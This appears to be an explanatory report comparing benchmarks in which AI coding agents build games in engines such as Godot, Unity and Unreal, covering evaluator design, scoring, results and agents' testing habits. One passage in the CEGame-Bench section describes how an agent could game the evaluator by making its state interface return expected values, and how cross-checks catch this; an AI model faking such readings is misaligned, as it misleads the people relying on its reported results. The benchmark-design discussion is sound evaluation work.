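The porting scores are weak evidence about making a new game in Unity, because the agents had the original source code and a prepared Unity project, much as the agents that rewrote Bun had the Zig code. Opus 5's ports also scored much higher for structure (90.5) than for visual quality (58.4). A benchmark covering five engines directly tests making a new game in Unity.

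### Why SWE-Game's mechanics scores are so low

In SWE-Game, mechanics were among the weakest parts of the games. Working from a brief, Opus 5 scored 27.6 for mechanics, 48.3 for content and 69.2 for visuals. In GameCraft-Bench, however, mechanics were the best category for the older Opus 4.7.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two benchmarks measure different things under the same name. GameCraft-Bench's judge checks whether a mechanic is visible in a short video. SWE-Game checks the state of the engine and replays input from the reference game in the agent's game, with the original timing. If the character jumped slightly lower in the agent's game, a button press timed for the original might drop it into a gap, although a person would adjust after one try. Some tests place the player at a suitable starting point, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

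The scores suggest these tests are very strict. With a full design document, Opus 5 scored 33.0 for mechanics and MiniMax M3 scored 32.8, although Opus was well ahead in every other component. So a mechanics score of 33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the rules were broken.

However, there is good evidence that checks inside the engine are more accurate than a video judge. People labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 games made by agents. The checks accepted 91% of the 452 behaviours that worked and caught 94% of the 748 that didn't, while a model that watched videos accepted 81% and caught 75%. The video judge's error rates imply that it would have reported 46% of the behaviours as working, when only 38% did. GameCraft-Bench uses a different judge and different tasks, so its scores can't be corrected by the same amount, but its judge may well miss similar faults.

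SWE-Game also uses a model to judge visual quality, with rubrics adapted from GameCraft-Bench, but the model's score has a weight of only 15% when agents build a game. The model's scores correlated strongly (0.83) with people's ratings of 200 clips, although a game can look better than it feels to play. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) instead has people play the games and choose which they prefer.

When Chen and colleagues removed the reference videos from the brief, the judge's scores for visual presentation fell by 9.0 points for Opus 5 and 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but its scores for content rose by 9.9 and 6.0. Perhaps agents given the videos copied what they saw and added less of their own.

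Weighting the components equally would change SWE-Game's results more than GameCraft-Bench's. For games built from a brief, content counts for 42.5% of the score and the design document for only 2.4%. If all five components counted equally, Opus 5 would still win, with 56.0 instead of 50.4, but GPT-5.6 Luna would overtake Grok 4.6, by 50.7 to 48.1, because its design documents are excellent. That ranking seems less useful to anyone who wants a game.

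Equal weights would also reverse the surprising result about skeletons. Opus 5 would score 68.0 with a skeleton and 65.3 with a design document, mainly because the skeleton tasks also give credit for keeping the supplied structure intact, an easy component on which it scored 94.6. Its content score would still fall, but the average would not show it.

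## Building whole games on five engines: CEGame-Bench

A benchmark that uses only Godot can't show whether an agent is good at making games or just good at using Godot. CEGame-Bench, released in October 2026, tests agents on building whole games in five engines: Defold, Godot, Roblox Studio, Unity and Unreal Engine. A group from China's National University of Defense Technology, Nanjing University and three other institutions describes it in *From Code to Playable Systems*. The agents usually delivered a project that built and opened, but the evaluator could play the game to its ending in only 16% of runs.

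### One hour, from an empty project

CEGame-Bench has 50 games, ten for each engine. The researchers adapted 33 of them from open-source games, with new names and numbers, and designed the other 17 themselves. The games include puzzles, action games, role-playing games, simulations and stories. All are single-player and run offline, and they average two or three scenes.

The agent starts with a project that opens and runs but contains no game. It also gets a manual for the engine's tools and a 15-part design document that covers everything from the controls to what the game must save. The project includes the art and sound, which the agent has to put together but not make. The agent has one hour, whereas runs in *3D GameDev Arena* last several hours and start without a project.

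The researchers tested six models in four harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in both OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek's own harness, so there were seven combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every game three times, for a total of 1,050 runs.

### How one program can play every game

The evaluator has to work with games that differ in structure, as in SWE-Game, and also in language and file format. Instead of the object labels that Chen and colleagues used, CEGame-Bench requires every game to provide a small state interface with three commands:

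- read a named value, such as the player's position
- load a named state, such as the start of a later level
- restart the game

None of these commands can act for the player, so the evaluator can only act in the game by sending key presses or other input through the engine's normal input system.

In one of the games, *Driftfolk Chronicle*, the player presses Shift to dash, and each dash spends a charge. The evaluator reads the number of charges, presses Shift, and checks that the character moved and that the number fell by exactly one. The design document also sets a 0.4-second cooldown between dashes, so the evaluator checks that a second dash fails after 0.2 seconds and works after 0.5 seconds. When no charges are left, Shift must do nothing. The evaluator also quits the game, reopens it, and checks that the player has kept any upgrades.

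An agent could try to cheat by making the interface return the values the evaluator expects. The evaluator therefore checks each reading against other evidence, such as the screen image, a log entry or a related value. For example, an interface that always returned the same number of dash charges would fail as soon as the player dashed.

The evaluator can load later levels directly, so the agent can still earn points for the third level even if a door in the first is broken. But this also means a game can earn points for a level no player could reach. To catch this, the evaluator also tries to play the whole game from the title screen, using only the player's controls. It reads positions during play and adjusts its input, so a slightly lower jump is less likely to ruin the attempt than with the fixed recordings in SWE-Game.

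### Testing the evaluator

For each game, engineers working with coding agents built a reference implementation, which took 6 to 14 hours of an engineer's time. Someone who had not seen the implementation wrote the evaluator from the design document. The researchers then ran the evaluator on several versions of the game.

| Version | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference game | At least 90 points out of 100 | 96.4 on average |
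| Second version with a different structure | Within 2.5 points of the reference | 2.0 points apart on average |
| Untouched starting project | At most 6 points | 4.1 on average |
| Four deliberately broken versions | Fault detected, with little effect on unrelated checks | All 200 detected |

One broken version doesn't compile, and each of the others has a fault in player feedback, a scene change or saved data. The second version shows that the evaluator doesn't simply reward games built like the reference.

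The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers rewrote and retested any task that missed one of these requirements, so every released task was bound to meet them. Agents also make subtler mistakes than these four. SWE-Game's comparison with human labels was a harder test.

### Six scores for one game

A game has 47 checks on average, in six categories. The last two columns show the average scores of two agents on the Roblox Studio games.

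| Category | Points | What it covers | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 10 | The project builds and opens at the right scene | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 30 | The required levels, characters and menus exist | 9.0 | 25.5 |
| Mechanics | 20 | The rules work, including what the player may not do | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Lifecycle | 20 | Scene changes, endings, restarts and saved games work | 10.0 | 12.5 |
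| Feedback | 10 | The player can see or hear the result of an action | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Presentation | 10 | The screen looks as good as the reference game's | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Opus 5 earned 9.0 of the 10 points for integration. In the next four categories, which measure gameplay, it earned 9.0 + 3.0 + 10.0 + 4.5 = 26.5 out of 80 points, or 33%. Anyone who only checked that its projects opened would have thought them nearly perfect. This gameplay score is the median among the 35 pairings of an agent with an engine.

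Scripts score the first five categories, which add up to a functional score out of 90. Opus 5 scored 35.5 here. GPT-5.6 Sol judges presentation from screenshots, and a game can earn at most half of the presentation points if the complete playthrough fails. Because Sol is also one of the agents being tested, the researchers rank the agents by functional score.

Within a category, the evaluator groups checks that test the same requirement and gives each check a weight from 1 to 3. The score for the category is

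S = W × Σ(b × p)

where W is the category's maximum, b is a group's share of the category and p is the weighted share of the group's checks that the game passes. Suppose the dash accounts for a quarter of the mechanics score. (The quarter is invented, but the weights are real.) The checks that the dash moves the player and spends one charge have a weight of 3 each. The checks for the 0.4-second delay, for dashing without charges and for the maximum number of charges have a weight of 2 each. If an agent gets everything right except the delay and the rule about dashing without charges, it passes 8/12 of the group by weight and earns 20 × 0.25 × 8/12 = 3.3 points out of a possible 5.

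The researchers note that none of this measures whether a game is enjoyable. It measures whether the game matches its design document.

### Projects that build and games that play

Agents averaged 8.9 to 9.7 of the 10 integration points on each engine, but they earned less than half of the gameplay points in 26 of the 35 pairings. The researchers call this difference the "artifact-to-play gap". The table gives functional scores out of 90.

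| Model and harness | Defold | Godot | Roblox Studio | Unity | Unreal Engine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 62.7 | 49.8 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5 | 21.5 | 38.6 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 48.8 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 60.5 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek Harness | 41.6 | 35.4 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 25.8 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
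| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 5.8 | 14.5 | 23.6 | 55.7 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 33.2 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 41.1 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than the other models and was the only one to earn more than half of the gameplay points on every engine. Across all agents, the evaluator reached the game's ending in 16% of runs. Only 4%, or about 42 runs, fully solved the task, which also requires the game to still work after a restart and after being reopened, and to pass every check with the highest weight.

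A person might be able to finish somewhat more than 16% of the games. The evaluator stops if it gets stuck on one action or uses twice as many inputs as the reference playthrough, where a patient player might find a way around the problem. But the low gameplay scores show that most of the games had many other faults.

Other benchmarks have found the same gap. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which tests browser games, concludes that agents find it easier to produce something that looks plausible than a rich game that still works after changes. In *CraftBench-UE*, agents add single features to an existing Unreal project. One task asks for a glide that slows the character's fall and uses up power. Seven submissions passed the checks on their saved files but failed when the game ran. The glide switched on in all seven and used power in six, but the character didn't glide in any of them. An agent that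 checked only the power meter could easily have believed the feature worked.

The Godot ranking is surprising given the results of the Godot benchmarks. Opus 5 won every category of SWE-Game, but here both versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat it by more than 12 points. Perhaps Opus 5 did better in SWE-Game because having to submit recordings of its games led it to run them. In CEGame-Bench, it spent only 0.2% of its steps playing. The time limits and tasks also differ, so this is only a guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ranked much higher here than in GameCraft-Bench, probably because it didn't have to submit the recordings that Luo and colleagues required.

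### The engineers' games

The reference games had an average functional score of 87.3, compared with 65.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator could finish every reference game. The engineers also used coding agents, so these results show that the design documents are clear enough to follow and that people can build almost complete games with such agents.

The gap in scores between the references and the agents' games is a poor measure of how much better people are than agents. The researchers point out that the references don't represent unaided human skill. Each reference also had to score at least 90 out of 100 before its task could enter the benchmark, which partly explains the references' high average, while the agents' games went through no such filter.

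The engineers also had 6 to 14 hours, while the agents had one. The researchers argue that time doesn't explain the gap, because agents ended about 90% of their runs before the hour was up. This is a good argument against the idea that the deadline interrupted nearly finished games. But the instructions warned of a hard limit with no extension, which might have led agents to plan smaller games or stop early. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same number of hours and a prompt to keep working, without an engineer to direct it. That would help separate the value of the engineers' judgment from that of the extra time.

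### From missing levels to broken restarts

Better agents tend to fail in different gameplay categories than weaker ones. The researchers split the 35 pairings into thirds by functional score and looked for the category in which each third earned the smallest share of the available points.

In the lowest-scoring third, completeness was most often the weakest category. The agents earned only 12% of the completeness points, so most of the required content was missing or didn't work. In *Captain2D Platformer*, a game made in Unreal, the project built successfully and the interface showed the correct starting health, but the character, enemies and springs were all below the room, and the player couldn't reach the goal.

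Mechanics was usually the weakest category in the middle third. In *RollBall*, also in Unreal, the traps worked and each correctly counted once. But the holes on the screen weren't where the traps were, so a trap could go off while the ball was on floor that looked safe. A script that checked only the number of hits would have missed this mismatch.

The best third of the games had the most trouble with the lifecycle category. *Relay Foundry*, made in Roblox Studio, scored 95.7 out of 100. The evaluator completed all three of its orders, and the game handled wrong moves correctly. It lost points on restarting and because its buttons covered signs in the game world.

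The order makes sense, because an agent has to build a level before it can get the level's rules wrong, and saving is hard to test until there is a game to save. But the order is based on few pairings. In the lowest third, completeness was weakest in five pairings and mechanics in four, so one different result could have produced a tie. In the highest third, lifecycle was weakest in five of 11 pairings.

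### The same game in another engine

Which agent ranked best depended heavily on the engine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex, for example, came second on Roblox Studio and last on Unreal. The seven combinations form 21 pairs, and the rankings on these two engines put 12 pairs in the same order and nine in the opposite order, which is not much better than chance. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is (12 − 9)/21 = 0.14. Even the two most similar rankings differed on four pairs.

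Each engine has its own games, so the averages in the results table can't show which engine is easiest for agents. To compare engines, the researchers had agents rebuild some of the games in another engine. For each pair of engines, they took the five hardest games from each engine, kept the rules and scoring the same, and did not show agents the original code. The table shows how many more points the same games earned on Unity or Unreal than on the other engine.

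| | Compared with Defold | Compared with Godot | Compared with Roblox Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | +11.6 | +10.4 | −4.3 |
| Unreal Engine | +21.2 | +21.5 | +8.5 |

Agents did better with Unity and Unreal even though these engines are harder for them to operate and a Godot project is mostly text. The researchers' explanation is that Unity and Unreal check more of a game before it runs. Suppose the script for the fox game calls a function misspelled as "colect_coin". In Unity or in Unreal's C++, the compiler rejects the name and reports the line. In Defold, the mistake may cause no error until the fox touches a coin, and an agent that never plays that far won't see it. Godot also leaves many such errors until the game runs. Roblox Studio analyses scripts in its editor, which could explain why Unity and Unreal had less of an advantage over it.

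Kimi K3's results provide some support for this. It never played its games or looked at a picture of them, so it relied entirely on errors reported while it was building them. It earned no gameplay points on Defold, but its functional score on Unity was 55.7, not far behind Opus 5.

The explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by hiding the compiler's messages from an agent. Models may also have learned from more Unity and Unreal code than from Defold code. The researchers note that changing the engine also changes the starting project and the tool manual, so the comparison covers the whole set of tools.

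*CraftBench-UE* suggests that checks before play don't fully explain how well agents do. Unreal programmers can write C++ or use Blueprint, a visual language made of connected boxes. Seven models attempted the same ten features in both languages and faced the same tests. With one set of editor tools, they completed 46 of 70 attempts in C++ and 25 of 70 in Blueprint. With another set, they completed 50 and 20. Agents did much worse in Blueprint even though it also compiles before the game runs. In 39 Blueprint runs across the wider benchmark, the agent followed every reported editing error with an edit that went through, but 16 of the submissions still failed. CEGame-Bench allows both languages in Unreal, so an agent's score there may depend partly on which one it chooses.

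The engine's effect also varied greatly between agents. When *Coolant Cargo* moved from Roblox Studio to Unreal, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 83.0 to 90.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in its own harness rose from 10.0 to 87.9. Adding a fixed number of points to a Godot score therefore cannot predict a score in Unreal. The researchers warn that with only ten games per engine, the rankings and the effects of changing engines are uncertain. A larger test would be expensive, since a single Unreal run can use tens of millions of tokens.

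### Why more steps didn't mean better games

Agents that did more work didn't generally make better games. On Unreal, runs averaged up to 295 steps and 65 million tokens, depending on the agent, partly because every repair meant waiting for the engine to compile and import the project again. In a sample of agent-game pairings, those that averaged more than 200 steps all scored below 40 points. The runs that reached the time limit averaged 16.3 points, and the researchers found that these agents had stalled or were stuck in loops.

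A hard game or a hard-to-fix bug both lowers the score and makes the run longer, so long runs would tend to have low scores even if every additional step helped a little. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that extra work makes a game worse.

How the agents used their steps may matter more. None spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing the game or looking at it. Opus 5 spent 2.4%, and used most of its steps for reading, planning and similar activities. Playing more isn't enough by itself, since GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex both reached 13.3% but their average scores were 30 points apart.

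Agents in *CraftBench-UE* had similar habits. With the first set of tools, they inspected their saved files in 149 of 175 Blueprint runs but read values from the running game in only 24. Their instructions allowed at most one playtest, which probably explains some of the difference.

Most runs ended because the agent decided that its game was finished, and agents are bad at judging this. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents that keep adding features to the same software. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests. After a stage failed, the agent never noticed the error in 94.9% of cases. When agents did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so they seem to have more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

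### Game Completion Boost

The researchers used these findings to write Game Completion Boost, an agent skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). The skill covers how to test and repair a game but contains nothing about any particular game. The fox game from earlier can illustrate the steps.

1. List the checkpoints. The agent turns the design document into a list of things to test, such as "the fox can cross the second gap". For each one, it notes which checkpoints have to come first, which files are involved and what would count as evidence.
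2. Build a path through the game. The agent completes the route that the player needs and starts the game early.
3. Play and compare. The agent presses the keys and looks at pictures from before and after. It then compares them with the game's internal values or its log. This is how it could catch a trap like the one in *RollBall*, which went off on safe-looking floor.
4. Save before repairing. If the fox falls into the second gap, the agent saves a copy of the project, writes down what it thinks is wrong and marks every checkpoint that already works as protected.
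5. Discard old results. Suppose the agent makes the fox jump higher. A script detects which files have changed and cancels the test results that depend on them. If the change affects a shared file, it cancels all of them.
6. Test again, then keep or undo the change. The agent tests the second gap and every protected checkpoint. If the fox now clears the gap but hits its head on a platform in the first level, the agent restores the saved copy. It also records why the repair failed, and the script won't let it try the same idea for the same problem again.
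7. Finish. The agent plays the whole game from start to end and, if the game has to save anything, closes and reopens it.

The sixth step guards against repairs that break something else, but only in parts the agent thought to test. The agent also interprets the results itself and never sees the hidden evaluator, so it can still overlook a fault in a picture.

The researchers tried the skill with three models in Codex, on 15 of the more difficult games, three from each engine.

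| Model | Functional score without the skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.6 | 71.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 | 41.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.7 | 34.0 | 24.3 |

Each model improved most in the categories where agents at its level tended to fail. Sol and Terra gained most in completeness and mechanics, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which started from a much higher score, gained most in lifecycle.

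The comparison favored the runs without the skill in one respect, because their score comes from the best of three earlier runs of each game. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. Scores for the same game typically varied by about eight points between runs, which would shift an average over 15 games by only about two.

It's less clear which part of the skill helped. The researchers compared the full skill with no skill, so the gain could come from the list of checkpoints, the comparison of pictures or the option to undo a repair. Agents had one hour in both conditions but usually stopped early, so the skill may have helped partly by making them keep working. The researchers also designed the skill after studying failures on this benchmark and tested it on games from the same benchmark, so it might help less with other games.

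CEGame-Bench didn't test the skill in other harnesses or on GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. Astra already spent a larger share of its steps playing and viewing its games than most of the others, so the skill might help it less. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex spent just as large a share and still gained 21 points with the skill.

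## Building 3D games from an empty folder: 3D GameDev Arena

In November 2026, researchers at Fudan University and three other Chinese institutions presented *3D GameDev Arena*, in which agents start from an empty folder, find or generate their own 3D models and typically work for several hours. People then play the games and vote for the ones they prefer, whereas CEGame-Bench didn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the games. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on tests of the game rules, but players much preferred Astra's games.

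### Slices of commercial games

The benchmark has 108 tasks in 14 genres. The researchers based the tasks on popular commercial games and cut each large game into one to three "vertical slices", each of which keeps one kind of play in full detail and leaves out the rest. A task inspired by *Monster Hunter*, for example, consists of a single boss fight. The easier tier includes some 2D games, while the harder tier is entirely 3D.

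Each specification is 2,500 to 5,100 words long. One describes a two-lap kart race through a cartoon town against three computer-controlled drivers. Drifting fills a gauge from 0 to 100, and a full gauge earns a booster. The player can store two boosters. Pressing Ctrl uses one, unless a boost is already active.

The specification ends with acceptance criteria, which a separate agent writes before any game exists. One criterion is that steering while the kart stands still must not fill the gauge. The agents building the game therefore know roughly what the tests will cover, whereas Luo and colleagues hide their rubric.

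The specification also determines most of the design, so if players prefer one kart race to another, it should be because its agent built it better.

### From an empty folder to a web page

In the planning stage, a lead agent studies the specification and writes a plan for each file, but no game code. It sends sub-agents to search the web for free 3D models. If they find nothing suitable, they can generate up to five models per game with Meshy, a service that creates 3D models from text or pictures. In the execution stage, another agent gives each planned task to a sub-agent, reviews the result and records progress in a file. It also plays the game in a browser and fixes the problems it finds. The finished game has to run offline as a web page.

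The researchers supplied this way of working through agent skills, so the results reflect the model, harness and skills together. They tested four pairings of model and harness, which they call configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI, and GLM-5.3 in Zcode.

The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and 692 to 1,067 tool calls, depending on the configuration. The longest run made 14,407 model calls and used 2.13 billion tokens, about 148,000 per call, and most of those tokens were text the model had already read. In an average game, Astra read about 5 million new tokens and reread 200 million from the cache.

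In every configuration, builds that became playable used 20–30% fewer tool calls than builds that stalled. The researchers don't report what share of builds stalled, which anyone who wants a finished game would need to know.

### Tests written for each finished game

3D GameDev Arena lets agents organise their code however they like, so the evaluation has to adapt to each game. SWE-Game, by contrast, has agents label their objects, and CEGame-Bench has them provide a state interface.

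Before looking at any game, the evaluator splits each acceptance criterion into a final list of smaller requirements. Several independent test writers then study the finished code and write tests for each requirement, so the same requirement can be tested differently in different games. For example, an attack may have to begin with a windup that lasts 30% of the time between attacks. One game may store the windup's length as a number that the test can read, while in another the test has to measure the time between the start of the attack and the blow.

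A requirement passes only if all its tests pass. The score for a game is

functional score = 100 × the average, over all criteria, of (requirements passed ÷ requirements in the criterion)

In an example with invented counts, a kart race that passes three of four requirements about boosters, all five about steering and one of two about restarting would score 100 × (0.75 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 75.

Because the tests differ between games, a faulty test can lower one agent's score without affecting the others. A reviewer audits the tests once, but the researchers don't report how many remained wrong. They leave out criteria that the evaluator couldn't test. This avoids penalizing an agent for a broken test, but it may also excuse code that is unusually hard to test.

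### Short recordings of play

The second evaluation covers what a player sees and how the game responds. A model reads the specification and lists key moments, such as entering the main scene or reaching the results screen. An agent then plays the game and takes a short burst of screenshots at each moment.

A judge model scores 3D presentation by comparing recordings of each game with those of four fixed reference games. In an endless-runner task, GPT-6.1 Sol's game won all eight comparisons and scored 75.5. GLM-5.3's game had a tutorial panel that kept covering the runner and the nearby track. The game lost all eight comparisons by a clear margin and scored 17.2, which was also GLM-5.3's median score.

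Playability combines two ratings from 1 to 5. Control measures whether the player gets a clear and timely response to an action, and flow measures whether the player knows what is happening and what to do next.

The researchers tested both scores by deliberately damaging games. Only the presentation score fell when they repainted a scene in one flat colour, and only the control score fell when they removed the effects that show a hit. Each score responded to the kind of damage it should detect, but this doesn't show that the scores match players' opinions.

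The agent reached only 37% of the recorded moments by ordinary play. It reached the rest using a tool that could set the game's state. Counting only the moments reached by ordinary play barely changes the playability scores, but a good score doesn't mean a person could finish the game. CEGame-Bench's evaluator reached the ending in only 16% of runs.

### Blind votes

In the third evaluation, visitors to a public website play two games made for the same task and vote without knowing which configuration made which game. The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each configuration a strength β. The probability that players prefer a's game to b's is

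P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βa − βb))

This is the earlier formula a/(a + b) with each strength written as a power of e. The preference score is 100 times the average of these probabilities over the other three configurations.

The researchers don't publish the strengths, but the preference scores imply values of about 1.50 for both Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.36 for GLM-5.3 and 0 for Kimi K3. (Only the differences matter, so the zero is arbitrary.) For Astra, this gives

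- against Kimi K3: 1 / (1 + e^−1.50) = 0.818
- against GLM-5.3: 1 / (1 + e^−1.14) = 0.758
- against GPT-6.1 Sol: 1 / (1 + e^0) = 0.500

The average is 0.692, so Astra's preference score is 69.2. Players would choose its game over Kimi K3's about 82% of the time.

A voter can also choose a tie or "both bad", and either counts as half a win for each side. Two dull games therefore affect the ranking the same way as two excellent ones. The researchers set out to learn whether the games are fun, but readers can't tell that from preference scores without the number of "both bad" votes, which the researchers don't publish.

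### Equal on the rules, far apart with players

All scores in the table are out of 100. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons a configuration won, with no adjustment for its opponents.

| Configuration | Functional | 3D presentation | Playability | Preference | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 |
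| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| GLM-5.3, Zcode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 | 30.6 |

The best configuration earned less than two-thirds of the functional score, even though it had the acceptance criteria in advance. Astra, which was also among the strongest models on desktop tasks, scored below GPT-6.1 Sol, the other OpenAI model, and 0.4 points below Kimi K3.

Astra and Kimi K3 had similar functional scores, but their preference scores were 69.2 and 25.9. The functional tests don't cover what appears on screen, so they can't detect an ugly world, an awkward camera or unreadable text. Part of the difference is visible in the recordings, where Astra led by 17.8 points on presentation and 5.2 on playability on the tasks that both attempted.

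Appearance doesn't fully explain how players ranked the games, though. The judge rated the look of GLM-5.3's games much lower than that of Kimi K3's, but players ranked GLM-5.3's games slightly higher. The researchers point out that the judge sees short, silent clips, while players experience a whole session. The judge would therefore miss the music, the difficulty and any slowdown that starts after five minutes.

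### The missing vote count

The appendix explains how the researchers weighted and combined the votes, but doesn't give the number of votes or a margin of error. The researchers write there that a completed study must disclose both, and that its uncertainty estimate must account for several votes coming from one person.

Astra's lead over Kimi K3 is large enough to show even in a small sample. With only 30 independent direct votes, an 82% win rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which still leaves Astra with a clear majority. The order of the bottom two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, is much less certain. Their raw win rates are only three points apart, and it would take about 120 direct votes to distinguish GLM-5.3's implied lead of 59% to 41% from an even split.

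Other studies that use human votes report more detail about their ratings. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which has people compare videos made by agents, gives a 95% interval for every rating and rank. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares chat answers, bases its ratings on 795 votes in one stage and 1,096 in the next. It also adjusts for style, because people tend to prefer longer and more formatted answers. Graphics may similarly affect votes about games, and a single overall vote can't separate attractive graphics from enjoyable play.

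People also disagree about what is fun. For *RTSGameBench* (2026), four experienced strategy game players compared pairs of games blind. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.62 on whether a game matched the request and 0.51 on fun and balance. For *GAMEGO* (2026), six hired experts played every game to the end before choosing. An open website can attract more typical players, but some may vote after playing only a small part of a game.

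### Testing by reading code and by running the game

The researchers looked for an explanation in the agents' logs. The last three rows show how the agents divided their debugging.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tool calls | 1,067 | 921 | 1,045 | 692 |
| Median tokens, in millions | 162 | 122 | 202 | 70 |
| Median lines of code | 2,328 | 2,885 | 7,572 | 13,824 |
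| Median debugging calls | 103 | 55 | 160 | 104 |
| Static checks and unit tests | 8.4% | 11.2% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| Builds and project tests | 83.3% | 76.8% | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Browser tests | 8.1% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 21.1% |

A static check examines code without running it, for instance to confirm that a kart's speed is always a number. A unit test runs one small piece of the code, such as the function that fills the drift gauge. Neither draws the game, so both can pass even if the camera is misplaced inside the kart.

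Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 used these two kinds of check for most of their debugging. The OpenAI models mostly built the project and tested it as a whole. The researchers conclude that unit tests raise functional scores, while testing the running game makes it appeal more to players.

The numbers in 3D GameDev Arena support this conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. Browser tests, the only category that necessarily involves running the game in a browser, made up a larger share of debugging for the two configurations that players liked less. Multiplying the shares by the average number of debugging calls gives about 14 browser tests per game for Astra and 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 28 for Kimi K3 and 25 for GLM-5.3. The conclusion depends on counting builds and project tests as live testing. That may be fair if those tests opened the game, but a successful build alone doesn't reveal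 problems such as a bad camera.

The claim about functional scores has a similar problem. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest share of static checks and unit tests and the best functional score, while GLM-5.3 had almost the largest share and the worst functional score.

The preferred configurations also wrote much less code. The researchers suggest that large files may make it harder for an agent to track how the parts of a game affect each other, so later edits break earlier features. But GLM-5.3 wrote nearly twice as much code as Kimi K3, and players didn't like its games any less.

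### Model, harness or habit?

Each model ran in only one harness, and both preferred configurations used OpenAI models in Codex. The model's developer, the harness and the debugging style therefore changed together, so comparing the four configurations cannot show which of these, if any, explains the preference.

- OpenAI's models may simply be better at making 3D games. Their debugging habits could be a sign of that skill or have nothing to do with it.
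- Codex may help. One of the skills that guided browser testing in every configuration comes from OpenAI's own catalogue for Codex, so it may work better there. In CEGame-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better in Codex than in its own harness on Roblox Studio, but much worse on Unreal.
- The functional tie may be partly an accident. Each configuration covered a different subset of the tasks, and the researchers compare scores on shared tasks only for presentation and playability. If Kimi K3's subset was easier, its rules may really have been worse than Astra's.

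Differences in tasks can't explain the votes in the same way, because every vote compares two games made from the same specification.

Kimi K3 has also done well with human voters elsewhere. In July 2026 it came first on Arena.ai's Frontend Code ranking with 1,679 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. The technology site KOCPC reports that it led six of the seven categories and lost only gaming, to Claude Fable 5. Voters there also compare running applications, according to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. The two results don't conflict, because the Arena.ai competitors were older and most of the applications weren't long 3D projects. But the Arena.ai result makes it less likely that people just dislike the look of whatever Kimi K3 makes.

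A better test would run every model in every harness. *GameReplica* (2026), a benchmark for recreating web games from what appears on screen, compares different models in the same harness and different harnesses running the same model. To test the effect of debugging habits, researchers would also need to keep the model and harness the same, limit one group of agents to static checks, and require the other to play the games they build.

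The closest experiment tested CEGame-Bench's Game Completion Boost skill, which improved games without a change of model or harness but combined playtesting with other measures. Luo and colleagues also conclude that seeing the rendered game helps agents find faults that don't appear in code or logs. Similarly, *BigCodeArena* (2025) found that most AI judges became much more reliable when they could see the result of running the code. Watching the game therefore quite likely helps, but it's unknown how much of the 43-point gap in preference it accounts for.

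### Fitting outside models into a game

Agents had to supply their own 3D models, but most avoided doing so. In the playable builds the researchers inspected, GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra and GLM-5.3 averaged less than one downloaded model per game and built their worlds from about 8 to 17 simple shapes, such as boxes and spheres. Some of the OpenAI models' games also loaded 3D models through code while running, and it's unclear whether the averages include these. Kimi K3 used 13 downloaded models and 60 simple shapes per game.

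Only Astra managed to include AI-generated 3D models in playable games, and only in a small share of them. A single request to Meshy generates a model, but it takes several more steps to make the model work in a game. A kart can illustrate these steps, using invented numbers.

1. Size. The downloaded kart is 180 units long, but karts in this game should be 1.8 units long, so the agent has to scale it by 0.01.
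2. Direction. The kart faces right in its file, while the game moves karts forwards. Without a quarter turn, it drives sideways.
3. Pivot. The model rotates around a point at its rear bumper, so it swings like a gate when the player steers.
4. Contact. The wheels have to touch the road, and the collider has to match the visible body.
5. Appearance. The kart has realistic, shiny paint in a town made of flat cartoon colours.

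A character is harder still, because it needs a skeleton that the game can animate.

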